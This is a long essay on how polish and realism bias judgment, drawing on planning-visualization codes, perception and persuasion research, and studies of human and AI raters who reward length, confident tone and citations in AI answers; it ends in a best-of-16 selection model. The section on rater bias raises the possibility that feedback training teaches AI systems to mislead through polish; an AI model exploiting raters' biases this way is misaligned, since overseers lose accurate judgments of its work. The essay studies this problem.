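Interest means that the picture should hold people's attention without dazzling them. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the code, since sunsets and crowds are easy ways to hold attention. Legitimacy means that preparers should document their method and assumptions so that they can defend the result. Access means that the public can easily obtain the images.

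Of the six principles in Sheppard's code, representativeness is the main protection against idealization, because a sunlit picture can satisfy the other five. But judging what is typical takes local knowledge, and the code was a proposal with no legal force. MacFarlane and colleagues, who made visualizations themselves, supported the call for a code and wanted preparers to be more open about their choices. In *The ethics of Google Earth*, Sheppard and Cizek (2009) later discussed the ethics of "virtual globe" software, which many scientists untrained in visual communication had begun to use.

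### The Landscape Institute's four types

The Landscape Institute's guidance 06/19 divides technical visualizations into four types. A developer and the planning authority should agree on a type based on the picture's purpose, its users and the project's likely effect. The examples in the table come from the Institute.

| Type | What it is | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A photograph with the site and key features marked | A single house in a prominent place |
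| 2 | A computer model, usually without a photographic background | Early talks about a large clay tip beside a national park |
| 3 | A photograph with the proposal added, reasonably accurate | A small quarry or quarry extension |
| 4 | A photograph with the proposal added, plus data for checking it | A large wind farm at a public inquiry |

Type 4 includes what planners call verified views. The photographer uses a specified camera and lens, and records enough data for someone else to check the position and scale of the proposal. In sensitive places, surveyors may also measure the positions of the camera and nearby landmarks to within a metre.

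A verified view can be a plain outline. *Visual representation of development proposals*, a page by the consultancy NPA, lists four levels of verified view. Level 0 shows only the proposal's location and size, level 1 adds how visible it would be, level 2 adds its architectural form, and level 3 adds materials. Conversely, a photorealistic evening view may have no data behind it.

The guidance also covers some of the choices that flatter a plan. Under it, developers should use a reasonable set of agreed viewpoints, directions and times of day. Where the timetable allows, they should also show the project in the conditions in which it has the greatest visual effect, such as winter, when bare trees hide less.

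Photographers should also, where possible, work in clear weather and avoid clutter in the foreground, because these images serve mainly to show how a development would affect a view. Which conditions flatter a project depends on whether people are worried about seeing it or hoping to enjoy it. Sunshine flatters a public square, but haze would flatter a wind farm by hiding it.

The largest gap is that 06/19 applies only to technical visualizations. Illustrative images, including those for marketing, don't need a specific viewpoint. The Landscape Institute's *Guidelines for landscape and visual impact assessment* (third edition, 2013) still require these images to represent a project fairly. They also warn that the two kinds of image can look alike, so everyone involved needs to know which is which.

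The Landscape Institute marked 06/19 as under review in January 2024 but does not appear to have replaced it. In its *Spotlight on Landscape and Visual Impact Assessment (LVIA)*, the institute promises consultation during the review.

### Declarations for AI-generated images

Planning authorities in Britain have begun to regulate images made with AI. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and large infrastructure projects in England and Wales, introduced a policy in late 2024, according to the trade magazine Forecourt Trader. The current version, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, refers to regulations from 2026. Anyone who submits an image made or altered with AI must declare the use of AI, explain which parts it produced and how, describe their checks and take responsibility for the image's accuracy. The Inspectorate also cautions against exaggerated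 illustrations of a proposal. People who misuse AI risk having to pay costs.

Some councils ask for more detail. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions*, Mid Devon District Council requires applicants to specify which elements they changed, such as buildings or landscape features. On its general page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the council also asks whether anyone has independently reviewed or verified the AI content. In Scotland, Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asks people to name the tool they used.

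These rules depend on the tool used, regardless of what the picture shows. An applicant who uses AI to remove one litter bin must declare it, but an artist who adds forty cheerful pedestrians by hand does not have to. A declaration may also give readers little to check. In one of the Inspectorate's sample statements, a planning agent says that an AI-generated image is illustrative and that they consider it accurate. The sample includes no viewpoint, camera data or survey, all of which a verified view would need.

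### Accurate pictures that persuade unfairly

Even a verified picture can persuade unfairly, because somebody chose which view to show. Suppose a square will be sunny and busy for 200 of the roughly 4,400 daylight hours in a year. A picture of it in one of those hours could be accurate in every detail but show how the square looks for less than 5% of daylight hours.

According to Downes and Lange, Sheppard recognized that accuracy alone may not make a picture valid, but he also thought it dangerous to tolerate inaccuracy. People's reactions also don't reliably show which pictures are accurate. In *Computer-based visualization of forest management*, Lewis, Sheppard and Sutherland (2004) describe hand-edited photographs as highly believable to the public and decision-makers but of questionable accuracy, because they rely so much on the artist's judgment. Images can also persuade unfairly by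 accident. MacFarlane and colleagues warn that images sometimes provoke strong emotions about details their makers considered incidental.

A developer could reply that no picture is neutral. Every view has some weather and some time of day, and showing an empty square in the rain would be unfair too. I-beams and drains may matter to an engineer, but residents also need to know whether they would enjoy the place. This is a good argument for showing several views. Downes and Lange suggest showing parks and busy pedestrian areas in different seasons, and urban projects at night, but acknowledge that this would cost more.

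They are more cautious about strict rules, which could make all visualizations look alike. They also warn that bad guidelines could do as much harm as having none, and cite wind-farm images as a warning. They foresee that developers may produce a regulated picture to communicate the design and a freer one to convey its atmosphere. That would work only if voters gave each picture the right weight. Even then, a full set of verified views, in every season, would not reveal functional problems such as a corner where a bus can't turn.

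### Which rules could apply to AI outputs?

Several of these practices have plausible counterparts in AI evaluation. This is an analogy, since none of the planning research above tested people judging AI outputs.

A company that shows the best of fifty answers from its AI system is doing much the same as a property developer who picks the best angle. Evaluators could limit this by choosing the test cases and the format before they see any answers. Similarly, a city comparing AI-generated street plans could require the same views of every plan, including the tightest corner.

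Stating the method would give evaluators something to check. For an AI system's research proposal, the statement could include the sources, code and calculations, and the number of discarded attempts. As with planning images, data that let another person repeat the work would be much more useful than a bare statement that AI was involved.

Having someone independent of the proposer prepare the pictures is a less established safeguard, even in planning. The Landscape Institute wants authorities to agree on viewpoints and methods, but developers still commission the pictures, and Lewis and colleagues list the proponent's influence among the factors that shape a visualization. An AI model may write both a plan and the summary that recommends it. A different person or model could write the summary, but a second model might not be much more neutral if similar human feedback had trained it to favour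 the same kind of polish.

The rule on print size is harder to transfer to text. Planners can use a turbine's height to work out how large it should look on paper, but nobody has a comparable formula for how confident a paragraph should sound.

Comparing finished projects with their visualizations is the rule that transfers most easily to AI-generated proposals. Lewis and colleagues recommended this check, and Downes and Lange later did it. The equivalent for AI is an execution test, in which someone carries out a proposal and compares the result with the earlier judgment of it. This can be much faster than waiting for a park to open, since a proposed program may take only minutes to run. Evaluators can also test proposals that judges rejected, whereas planners seldom find out how a rejected park would have turned out.

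## Why do people trust realistic presentations?

Psychologists and economists have offered four main explanations. People overestimate how much they can learn by looking at a lifelike scene. How much they like the look of something affects how well they think it works. They are more inclined to believe claims that are easy to read and to expect outcomes that are easy to imagine. They also treat polish as a sign of effort, which was reasonable when polish took work but is much less so when an AI system can produce it in seconds. Most of the experiments used maps, screens or trivia questions, so the findings apply to AI proposals largely by analogy.

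### Naive realism

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) use the term for "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". They trace this faith to the misconceptions that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. Someone who believes all three will expect a lifelike display to work better than an abstract one, because they think they only have to look.

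People judge distance, for example, less accurately than they think. In a perspective view, an object twice as far away looks half as wide, but a stretch of ground running away from the viewer looks only about a quarter as long. People tend to assume that depth shrinks at the same rate as width, so they underestimate distances towards the back of the scene. Smallman and St. John report this error in 71% of the line drawings made by a large sample of psychology students.

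People also see less than they think they do. In an experiment by Simons and Levin, an experimenter stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two men then carried a door between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. More than half of the pedestrians didn't notice the change.

The theory grew out of studies for the US Navy on how to show ships and aircraft on tactical displays. Users liked miniature, realistic 3D icons and expected to do better with them. But in tests of naming, memory and visual search, they identified objects better with plain military symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons of them do too, whereas designers made the symbols easy to tell apart. Perspective also made the icons ambiguous. An aircraft flying level to the southeast could seem to point the same way as one descending to the east.

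Smallman and St. John found a similar mismatch with tools for noticing changes. People watching a busy display often miss changes, especially after an interruption. One tool automatically detected important changes and listed them in a table, which cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated missed changes. Users had underestimated how much it would help. Another tool replayed recent events at high speed, and many participants and fellow researchers expected it to be useful. People did worse with it than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching the replay.

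In another article called *Naïve Realism*, Smallman and Cook (2011) asked people to lay hidden routes across terrain. Participants again expected to need more realism than they needed. Those with high spatial ability corrected their expectations just by doing the task, but those with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback.

Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to stop people from preferring realistic displays that hinder them. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012) gave people weather maps with varying amounts of irrelevant information. The extra information made students slower and less accurate, yet they favoured the more complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were as likely as students to prefer realistic maps, and complex maps also made them slower and less accurate. In *The Cognitive Science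 of Visual-Spatial Displays*, Hegarty (2011) treats choosing and adapting a display to suit a task as a separate skill, and warns designers not to assume that users have it.

But a third of the time is far from always, and people's confidence in realism is sometimes justified. In *Is simpler always better?* (Stevens and Carlson, 2019), 60 people memorized a map of an unfamiliar place and then judged the directions between points in it. Those who studied a detailed satellite map were both more confident and more accurate than those who studied a plain schematic one. The comparison of 3D models of Brno doesn't fit the theory well either, since many people knew that the model they preferred was less informative. Smallman and St. John themselves suggest that users may want realism for a more sensible reason, the worry that a designer has removed something they need.

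For AI proposals, naive realism predicts that a lifelike rendering or a smooth video demonstration will raise judges' confidence more than their accuracy. A council member who has looked closely at the evening view of a street may feel they have checked it without having noticed the corner. The theory explains little about the effect of polished prose, because people don't think of reading a report as simply looking at the world.

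### From beauty to usefulness

A halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences judgments of other qualities. In the classic case, people expect a physically attractive person to have other good qualities. Researchers began to study the same effect in judgments of machines after an experiment with cash machine screens.

In *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) asked 26 people, including designers, engineers and secretaries, to arrange the same keys and displays on a screen. Then 252 students rated the layouts for beauty and for how easy they looked to use, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.589. The researchers also measured seven features that designers believed made a machine easier to use, such as keeping the cancel key away from the number keys. Six of these features correlated only weakly with how easy the layouts looked to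 use.

Kurosu and Kashimura concluded that looks may strongly affect people even when they are trying to judge function. But the remaining feature, the arrangement of the number keys, correlated more strongly with apparent ease of use (0.730) than beauty did, so the students were responding to at least one practical feature. A correlation also can't show whether beauty made the layouts seem usable or the reverse.

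Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, repeated the work in Israel in three experiments, which supported the original result. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, then tested whether the link held after people had used the machine. They had engineering students rate nine of the layouts and assigned each student one they had rated as beautiful, middling or ugly. For half of the students, the machine also had long delays and buttons that didn't work on the first press. The average task took 37.5 seconds on the faulty machines and 23.5 seconds on the others.

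After 11 tasks, the 124 students in the analysis rated the machines again. Students whose machines had beautiful layouts rated them as more usable, while the delays and faulty buttons made no significant difference to these ratings. The effect was fairly specific, since students didn't think beautiful layouts contained more information. The experiment was short, and each student used only one machine, so they had no faster one to compare it with.

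Later experiments mostly contradict this result. In *Is beautiful really usable?* (2012), Tuch, Roth and colleagues built four versions of an online shop, varying beauty and usability separately. Beauty did not affect how usable the 80 participants found the shop, but those who struggled with a hard-to-use version rated it as less beautiful afterward, apparently because they were frustrated. *The Interplay between Usability and Aesthetics* reports the same pattern for a prototype mobile phone, with 88 participants.

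Grishin and Gillan (2019), in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, expected beauty to affect usability ratings at first and this effect to fade with experience. For four days in a row, 117 people used a mock website for a medical practice to find a test result, check a bill and book an appointment. Usability ratings depended on how usable the site really was and rose with practice, but the more attractive versions were not rated as more usable. With about 30 people per version, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

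Beauty may have more influence when faults are mild or hard to see, which could explain the conflict. Tuch and colleagues made their bad shop very hard to use, and they suggest this may have reversed the effect. However, beauty made no difference to perceived usability when participants rated a screenshot before using the shop, either. Some evidence still favours the halo effect. Monk and Lelos painted can openers to make them more or less attractive, and people generally rated the more beautiful ones as more usable.

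A hiring experiment suggests that an attractive option may influence judgment partly by making its rivals look worse. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), evaluators saw job profiles with either real or AI-generated faces. The AI-generated faces were rated far more attractive, averaging 5.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. Evaluators advanced 84.8% of the profiles with AI-generated faces to an interview and 82.5% of those with real faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But evaluators who had been exposed to AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy.

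If AI proposals work the same way, a polished answer could win a comparison mainly because it makes the plain answer beside it look worse. An experiment that showed each answer alone would not detect this effect. Direct evidence shows that presentation affects trust in AI, though it doesn't single out beauty as the cause. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment that varied the design of AI search results while keeping the outputs constant. Some designs raised people's trust even when the results didn't deserve it.

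### Easy to read, easy to imagine

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were slightly more likely to judge the readable statements true, although the colour of the text is unrelated to whether a statement is true.

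The best-replicated finding of this kind is that people tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to process. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined many such experiments in *The Truth About the Truth* and found a medium-sized effect on average. There is less evidence that people find a statement more believable when the text is easier to read.

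Photographs can also make claims more believable even when they provide no evidence for them. In *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) asked people to judge trivia claims, such as one about the botanical family of macadamia nuts. People were more likely to believe that claim when it appeared with a photograph of the nuts. The team repeated the result in several experiments, but later found that the effect largely disappeared when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them.

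Well-known early experiments suggested that a brain scan made a scientific article more convincing. But *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people that found little or no effect. Adding a technical-looking picture to an AI system's research proposal may therefore sway readers less than one would fear.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, fans' expectations for a college football team shifted in a similar way after they imagined a good or a bad season.

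Koehler (1991) reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argued that to imagine or explain an outcome, people have to treat it briefly as true, and that this affects how they then interpret the evidence. Many experiments found the basic effect, although most predate the practice of registering analysis plans in advance.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely when the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, described an illness to students. Students who imagined having the illness thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

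The Americans who saw photorealistic streets said the images helped them picture the outcome. If people expect an outcome more when they can easily imagine it, those images should make a plan seem more likely to succeed as well as more attractive. A fluent step-by-step plan from an AI agent could have the same effect, because it describes each step going well and leaves readers to imagine the failures. But Carroll's participants imagined outcomes from words, and the researchers who tested photographs asked about trivia. Neither result shows that a picture of a finished street changes people's estimates of whether the city can build it.

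The photograph experiments also suggest that an illustrated proposal should have an advantage when an evaluator compares it with a plain one. Much of that advantage should disappear if every proposal is illustrated.

### Plans for the distant future

Many proposals concern events years away, and people consider different things when an event is distant. Liberman and Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, had students choose between assignments that varied in interest and difficulty. Difficulty mattered more to their choices when the work was due soon, and interest mattered more when it was due weeks later.

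Their explanation, which became known as construal level theory, is that people think about distant events more abstractly. They think more about why they would do something (its desirability) and less about how they would do it (its feasibility). In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) reviewed the broader link between distance and abstract thinking and found a medium-sized effect on average. Such averages are often too high because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

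Under the theory, a vivid image could push judgment in either direction. Vividness should make a plan feel closer and more concrete, so a judge might think harder about how to carry it out. Amit, Algom and Trope (2009), in *Distance-Dependent Processing of Pictures and Words*, found that people process pictures more easily when they show near things, and words more easily when they refer to distant things, which fits the idea that pictures feel close.

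The image's content should often have the opposite effect. A typical rendering shows the benefits of a finished street, such as shade and café tables, without the budget or the two years of roadworks. It gives viewers more reasons to want the street but nothing to help them judge whether the city can build it. In such renderings, the content seems likely to outweigh the feeling of closeness and strengthen the tendency to neglect feasibility. An equally vivid image of a bus stuck at the corner should weaken that tendency. These are predictions from the theory, and the experiments with students' assignments didn't test them.

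### Polish as a sign of effort

The other explanations mostly describe mistakes, but trusting polish can be rational. If careful people produce more polished proposals, polish is some evidence of care, even when a judge can't check the details.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Write F for "the proposal is feasible" and P(F) for the share of all proposals that are feasible:

P(F | polished) = P(polished | F) × P(F) / P(polished)

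Suppose a city receives 100 proposals, of which 40 are feasible and 60 are not. The table gives invented numbers for three situations.

| | Feasible proposals that are polished | Infeasible proposals that are polished | Chance that a polished proposal is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes a lot of work | 24 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 24/33 = 73% |
| AI polishes nearly everything | 38 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 38/95 = 40% |
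| Weak proposers use AI the most | 28 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 28/82 = 34% |

When polish takes a lot of work, a feasible proposal is four times as likely to be polished as an infeasible one (60% against 15%). Seeing polish raises a judge's estimate that a proposal is feasible from 40% to 73%. When AI polishes 95% of proposals of both kinds, polish carries no information and the estimate should stay at 40%. A judge who still trusts polish as before will be 33 percentage points too confident. If the proposers with the weakest plans rely on AI the most, polish becomes a reason to doubt a proposal.

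Even expensive polish is informative only if it is cheaper, or more worthwhile, for people with good proposals than for people with bad ones. Polish was probably never a very strong signal in planning, because a developer with enough money can buy beautiful renderings of almost anything, including the largely unbuilt Eko Atlantic.

Freelance work provides better evidence, because researchers can see who did the job well. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com and measures how closely each was tailored to the job, which is related to polish but not identical. Before large language models became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26. Most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for workers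 who tailored their applications, because tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carried no signal, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Careful human applicants also lose out, because good writing no longer sets them apart.

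Scientific papers show something closer to the last row of the table. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI assistance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

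This result counts against the idea that expert judges automatically reward impressive writing, but it doesn't prove that AI writing disguises weak research. Kusumegi and colleagues could detect AI use only imperfectly, and the scientists chose whether to use it. Reviewers may also have disliked prose that sounded like AI, whatever the quality of the science. The data end in June 2024, so the models were much weaker than current ones.

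Employers seem to have adjusted quickly as well. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which an applicant can't produce in seconds.

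*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes a different signal of reliability for AI-written text, a display of how many of its claims have passed verification. Like a work history, this display is useful only if it is harder to fake than good prose.

Judges can therefore learn to stop trusting polish, and feedback probably helps. An employer who hires someone because of a good letter soon finds out whether the person can do the job. Someone who rates two AI proposals usually doesn't find out whether either would have worked.

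## Do people who rate AI answers reward polish, and does training enlarge the effect?

People who rate AI answers reward both polish and accuracy, but being badly wrong loses an answer more votes than plain formatting does. Their most consistent bias is towards longer answers. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers makes even a modest bias harmful, as a short calculation shows. It is less certain how much training on human feedback teaches real systems to mislead people, because the best-known experiment on this had serious flaws.

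Most of this evidence is direct, since people judged AI-written text or code. It doesn't settle whether people who rate generated images, slides or web pages favour good looks over physical plausibility or function.

### Confident errors and fluent errors

Two experiments from 2023 varied style and correctness separately. The models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the designs still show how good style can hide a bad answer.

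In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarize news, describe products and write how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions about tone, such as to answer as if very knowledgeable or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

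| Tone | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the confident answers and the most in the cautious ones, the reverse of the actual order. Complex vocabulary did not have the same effect, since crowdworkers found errors about equally often in simple and complex answers. The researchers based their figures on about 60 answers or fewer per tone, and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

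For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, language mistakes and factual errors, and then edited the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. A total of 377 crowdworkers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. Twenty people whom the researchers call experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, compared a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

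The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A version rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
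| Correct, about 100 words, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

By the formula, crowdworkers would choose the long correct answer over the long one with major errors 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. Crowdworkers would also choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts would choose the short correct one 69% of the time.

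The crowdworkers largely could not tell good answers from bad ones, and they favored longer answers. The experts did much better but also favored length, rating a long answer with one minor error (1137) well above a short answer with none. The experts' ratings are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

### Accuracy and length in more recent votes

Experiments with planted errors are well controlled, but people who use AI systems usually vote on answers to their own questions. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 such votes on Arena from mid-2024 and mid-2025. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then estimated how much accuracy and each of thirteen other features, including length, tables and emoji, influenced the vote.

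Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the lower end of the scale. For a user with average tastes, an answer scored 7 for accuracy beats an otherwise similar answer scored 3 in 73% of votes, but a perfect answer beats one scored 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of votes, and an answer with an added table wins 54%.

The spread of lengths in the data suggests that an answer one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. By the researchers' estimates, tripling an answer's length offsets a drop in accuracy from 10 to about 6. Voters therefore reliably mark down nonsense, but they can rate a long answer with some mistakes as highly as a short one with none. A street plan with one corner too tight for a bus would probably fall in the range where voters judge accuracy least reliably, because nearly everything in it is right.

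Some of the preference for length is reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful information. The accuracy scores are imperfect. When the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high, a second AI judge agreed with the first on 81% of answers. Random errors in the scores would tend to make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. The researchers note that the latest models are much better than those in their sample.

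People may not realize how much presentation affects their ratings of AI answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from an AI system and then rated 29,347 answers. On average, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings of the answers were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and the language of refusals, which the survey didn't ask about, as with text measures of the qualities it did ask about.

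Those text measures are crude, because a program can't measure how factual an answer is from its wording. People looked more consistent when the measure was other participants' ratings of the models. Those who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that others had rated well for it. Chen and colleagues also found that people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length when rating. So people have some insight into their own tastes, at least when they describe them concretely.

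Voters' preference for longer answers also depends on the question. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.33 across all questions and 0.16 for simple factual lookups; a higher coefficient means that length did more to win votes. *SciArena* (2025) reports 0.14 for questions about scientific literature. The gap between factual lookups and questions overall suggests that many voters want detail where it is useful. If they simply mistook length for quality, length should help about as much when someone wants a date as when they want an analysis.

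### Citations and invented evidence

Citations are a harder test than length of whether raters reward polish. They make an answer look well researched, but a reader has to open the sources to check whether they support it.

On Search Arena, answers with more citations won more votes. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI system to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost equally, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of a citation without checking what it contained. This is a correlation, though, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons.

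Other studies of citations have found conflicting results. In *OmniScientist* (2025), AI-written literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher preference scores, and more selective ones often lost even though they used sources better. But voters on *SciArena* rewarded supporting citations and penalized irrelevant ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations in total, and penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

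Raters can see a mismatch with the reference list on the page, but they usually can't judge the quality of a source from it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) fits this explanation, since it found that length had a significant effect on votes but the quality and political leaning of cited news outlets did not. The penalty for irrelevant citations on SciArena fits less well, unless people who ask about scientific papers tend to know some of them already.

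Some readers also accept evidence that doesn't exist. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 129 people rated the reasoning in two short texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by AI. The AI text cited made-up studies. Thirty-three people scored it higher, and the reasons they gave included its concrete evidence and its references to relevant research.

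This is an example of polish without substance, but it doesn't show that readers usually prefer text with invented evidence. On average, the AI text scored lower than the human text, with 3.5 against 3.8 among people who had received instruction in logic and 3.6 against 4.2 among the rest. More than half of all participants preferred the human text, and some of them complained that the AI text lacked evidence. The experiment used only one pair of texts, and nobody saw the AI text without its citations, so the effect of the citations is unknown.

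### The effect of an AI label

Knowing that AI wrote something can lower its ratings. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions in 30 of those styles. The researchers then asked 556 people which version better matched each style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

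People who saw no labels chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. With correct labels the share fell to 47.8%, and with the labels swapped, so that the AI text appeared to be Queneau's, it rose to 61.5%. Swapping the labels on the same texts therefore changed the share by 13.7 percentage points. Some of that difference may reflect respect for a famous author, since the human label named Queneau. The researchers tested plainer labels only on AI judges, which still showed the bias.

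People don't necessarily rate an answer lower when they guess that AI wrote it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

Labeling work as AI-generated is a poor way to counter the effect of polish. When a rater compares two AI answers, the label applies to both, so it doesn't help the rater choose the sounder one. When a council considers a single AI-generated plan, a label may make members more reluctant to approve it, but it would do so equally whether or not the layout works.

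### Automated judges

Developers increasingly use AI systems as judges, but this doesn't remove the problem. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 was far better than crowdworkers at separating the long correct answer from the one with major factual errors. But unlike the human experts, it rated a correct answer with bad grammar below the error-filled one.

A newer study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), measures substance and style separately. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues had eleven AI models write cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 using the CV alone, the letter alone or both. The CV-only score is a baseline that the letters can't affect.

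When judges saw only the CV, they scored the stronger half of candidates 2.25 points higher than the weaker half. When they saw only the letter, they scored letters by the most favoured model 0.45 points above average and letters by the least favoured 0.53 below, although both models wrote for the same candidates and jobs. The most favoured model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points when judges saw the CV as well.

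Substance therefore mattered much more than style, and style mattered less when information about substance was available. But a small advantage in style can still decide close cases. In the worst pairing of models, the choice of letter-writer alone pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates out of the top group. Pagan and colleagues attribute the preferences mostly to measurable features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement.

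AI judges can also favour their own work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model scored its own feedback and feedback from teaching assistants. It rated its own higher than human raters did, and the assistants' lower. Labels can reverse this tendency. The AI judges in the Queneau experiment chose the AI version 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64.1% when it appeared to be written by a human. This difference was two and a half times as large as the one among people.

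### Picking the best of 16

A developer or user can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. This makes a bias for polish more harmful, because the bias is likely to have raised the winning answer's score. We can use a simple model to calculate how much more harmful the bias becomes.

Suppose a judge gives each proposal the score

score = f + bp + e

Here f is the proposal's feasibility, p is its polish, and e is noise in the judge's opinion. The number b is the weight the judge gives to polish. Assume that all three vary independently from proposal to proposal, follow bell curves and average zero. Feasibility and noise each have a variance of 1, and polish has a variance of v. Because the parts are independent, their variances add up:

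variance of the score = 1 + b²v + 1 = 2 + b²v

The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 standard deviations above zero, or 1.77 × √(2 + b²v).

A high score can come from feasibility, polish or luck. With bell curves, each part accounts for a share of the winning score equal to its share of the variance. Feasibility's share is 1/(2 + b²v), so

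expected feasibility of the winner = 1.77 × √(2 + b²v) / (2 + b²v) = 1.77 / √(2 + b²v)

The table gives the results for a judge who ignores polish and for one who gives it as much weight as feasibility.

| | Average score of the winner | Average feasibility of the winner | Average polish of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores polish (b = 0) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Judge rewards polish (b = 1), variance of polish 1 | 3.1 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
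| Judge rewards polish (b = 1), variance of polish 4 | 4.3 | 0.72 | 2.9 |

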